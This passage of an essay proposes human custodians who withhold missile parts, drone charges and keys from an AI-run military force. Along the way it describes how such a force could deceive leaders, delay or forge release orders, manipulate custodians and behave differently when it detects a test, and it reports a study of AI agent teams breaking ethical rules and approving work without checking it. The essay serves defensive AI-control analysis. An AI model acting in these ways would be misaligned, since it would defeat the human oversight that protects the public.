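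The best remedy is to give the leaders a separate source of information. A civilian agency could run a few satellites and radars, with human analysts and no data from the force. It would see far less than the force did, but it could check the force's most important claims, such as that missiles had been launched or an army was massing at the border. Two independent systems can still make the same mistake, and an enemy could fool both, but someone who had taken over only the force would find it much harder to deceive the leaders.

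The custodians could help a little in detecting deception. If the force falsely reported that an enemy had destroyed the depot, the people inside would know the report was false. They could be required to report such contradictions directly to the leaders, but have no right to refuse a valid order. A right to refuse would protect better against deception, but it would also let a handful of unelected people disarm the country.

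### Drones, explosives and computers

Drones are harder than missiles to keep from an AI-run force because there are so many of them. Ukraine makes 10 million a year and is aiming for 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of a single competition.

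A custodian could still hold the explosives. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) describes companies competing to supply the American military with cheap payloads that fit any drone design. The custodian could keep these payloads apart from the drones until someone needs them. But because the fitting is standard, a stolen charge would also work on almost any drone the thief had.

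Handing out the charges would be manageable. Ten million drones a year would need about 27,400 charges a day. If a custodian took five minutes to count out and record each charge, about 285 people working eight-hour days could issue them all, and far fewer could do it if they issued whole crates. The custodians could only limit how many charges the force had at one time, not judge whether each attack was authorized.

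In peacetime, the force could hold close to zero explosive charges, with a small allowance for exercises. Someone who took over the force would then have a great many unarmed drones, which could still spy on people or ram them but could not bomb a parliament. In a war on Ukraine's scale, a three-day supply would be more than 80,000 charges, enough for a terrible unauthorized attack. Custody of drones would therefore mainly protect a country at peace, as NATO's custodial system did.

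Drone charges are also much easier to replace than nuclear warheads. A German or Turkish squadron could not have built its own bomb, but an AI-run force that controls factories might make its own explosives or copy an arming part. The custody system's designers should therefore withhold something that is hard to manufacture and keep the factories that make it outside the force's control.

Computers are even harder to separate into a harmless part and a dangerous one. The machine that plans an air strike may also schedule fuel deliveries and arrange the evacuation of the wounded, so switching it off stops all three. A cyberattack also requires no munition that a custodian could lock up. Chip licences and divided keys could stop a whole AI model, but they cannot block it from one task while leaving it usable for another.

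A custodian is most useful for assets that are few, very destructive, slow to replace and not needed within minutes. Long-range missiles, large bombs and stocks of dangerous pathogens or chemicals meet most of these conditions. Missile interceptors must often fire within a minute or so, and they are less suited to attacking a city. A government could therefore leave interceptors with the force and put its custodians where they would prevent more harm.

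### The custodian's communications and staff

An AI-run force would probably operate the military networks, and custodians who relied on those networks would be in much the same position as the Commission's detachments in 1955. The force would find it hard to forge a well-designed release order, but it could delay the order, block a later cancellation, or falsely tell the custodians that their headquarters no longer existed.

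A small custodial unit can have its own network because it needs to send very little. The illustrative unit's messages might consist only of a daily count, an occasional release order and a cancellation. A simple radio system could carry these, and with a four-hour response time, leaders could even send an officer by car if the depot was near enough. The drive would use up some of the four hours, but the custodians could recognize the officer's face.

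Custodians would also need protection from the kind of persuasion that worked on General LeMay's keyholder. The AI systems in a force could try it on every custodian, every day, for years. *The Loss of Control Playbook* advises decision-makers to allow for the possibility that highly capable AI systems will manipulate poorly informed people into granting them more permissions. Custodians could reduce the danger by accepting only short, fixed-format messages from the force and having no conversations with it.

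The larger temptation would be to replace the custodians with AI systems, since 640 people who spend nearly all their time waiting are expensive and a machine could count parts more often. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons for caution. It compares a single AI agent with teams of agents set up as a consulting firm and a software company, on tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics.

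With Anthropic's Opus 4.1 model, the teams served the client's goals better than the single agent but broke the developer's ethical guidelines more often. When managers divided the work into narrow pieces, the ethical limits were left out. In the consulting firm, colleagues stopped emailing agents who raised objections. In the software company, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. A custodial unit that behaved like those reviewers would check only that an order was in the right format before handing over the parts.

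The ethical gap between teams and single agents may be shrinking. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly closed in two of the three settings but did not change in the third. Shen and colleagues found no such general gap in the OpenAI models they tested. A team of well-trained agents might eventually make a dependable custodian, but if it ran on the same model as the force, a flaw or backdoor in that model could affect both.

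AI systems could safely do some of the work, such as watching cameras and comparing inventories, as long as people kept custody of the parts and made the final decision to hand them over. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI developers, similarly requires two people, at least one of them a designated custodian, to approve any operation on a model's weights. Its guidance also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. In a custodial unit, rotation would also prevent anyone from spending years beside the same launcher.

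### If AI weakens the cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

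Coded locks are a risk for a custodian because the AI-run force may have some of the best code-breaking systems in the country. A missile may also stay in service for decades, and if AI solved the mathematical problem behind its lock in that time, the force might be able to forge a release order undetected. Keeping an arming part in a safe is slower but avoids this weakness, which is another argument for it.

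With only 40 locks, the custodian could secure them without difficult mathematics. He could put a different random twelve-digit number in each lock and keep the only other copy on paper. If a lock shut permanently after three wrong attempts, someone guessing would have three chances in a trillion of opening it, however capable his computers were. The lock could still fail if somebody stole the paper or read the number out of the hardware, so the custodian would need ordinary guards for the paper and tamper-resistant casings for the locks.

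Digital signatures are more useful for thousands of drones or computer chips, because nobody could manage a separate sheet of paper for each, so the discoveries matter more for those locks. The locks' designers can adopt the post-quantum standards, but should also make it possible to replace the signature method later. Any replacement has to go through the custodian, since a force that could update its own locks could also remove them.

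### How an AI-run force differs from an allied army

A NATO ally that seized American warheads would have broken an agreement and risked losing American protection. An AI-run force has no treaty to break and no territory of its own to defend. Threatening to shut it down might influence what it did, but a government could not rely on that. People who took over the force could still be punished, but only after they had been identified and defeated.

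Allied armies also consisted of people who might disobey, so a colonel planning to seize a bomb had to find soldiers willing to attack Americans they knew. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that automating the security forces weakens a similar restraint on governments, which is that they must avoid antagonizing those forces too much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow for disobedience like that of humans. Until someone builds a system that reliably refuses unlawful orders, the custodians may be the only people in the chain of action who can refuse them.

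An AI-run force could also fail all at once, whereas it is hard to imagine every American-armed squadron in NATO rebelling on the same morning. One software update could change the behaviour of all 40 launchers, and every group of custodians would then need help at the same time. Their reinforcements would have to be human, or run on systems unrelated to the force's own. This is another reason to keep the parts together in a few well-defended stores if the response time permits.

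In other respects an AI-run force would be easier to restrain than an ally. The government owns it and needs no foreign permission to enter its bases or remove its weapons. It can put locks on every missile without insulting anyone, whereas Kennedy's advisers worried about how it would look to lock only the allies' weapons. Engineers can also examine the force's software and run it in exercises with dummy parts to see whether it tries to launch without an order. The software might behave differently if it detected the exercise, but this would still be a better test than anyone could have made of a Turkish colonel's loyalty.

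Custody would also be less drastic than shutting the force down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a country whose defence depended on AI could not remove it from the military without endangering itself, and that control would be lost gradually through small decisions that each saved some time or money. A government in that position could still withhold the most dangerous parts of the force while the rest kept operating.

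The custodial arrangement could erode in the same gradual way. Someone would propose keeping the parts at the launchers to save two hours, and later fitting them permanently to save the cost of the crews. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders show toughness by writing stricter defence policies directly into their drones, then find that reversing them looks weak. A law that capped the number of fitted missiles would at least require the government to make the change publicly, and the custodians' daily count would show whether it was complying.

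The leaders who give the release order might be the problem. Blair and colleagues write that during the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch Soviet nuclear weapons for three days. A custodian who obeyed any valid code would have obeyed them. With Thor, a second government also had to agree. A country with an AI-run force would have to create that second decision at home, for example by giving a committee of the legislature its own code. The committee might have time to meet if it had four hours to respond, but if it had fifteen minutes, one or two of its members would have to be on call at all times.
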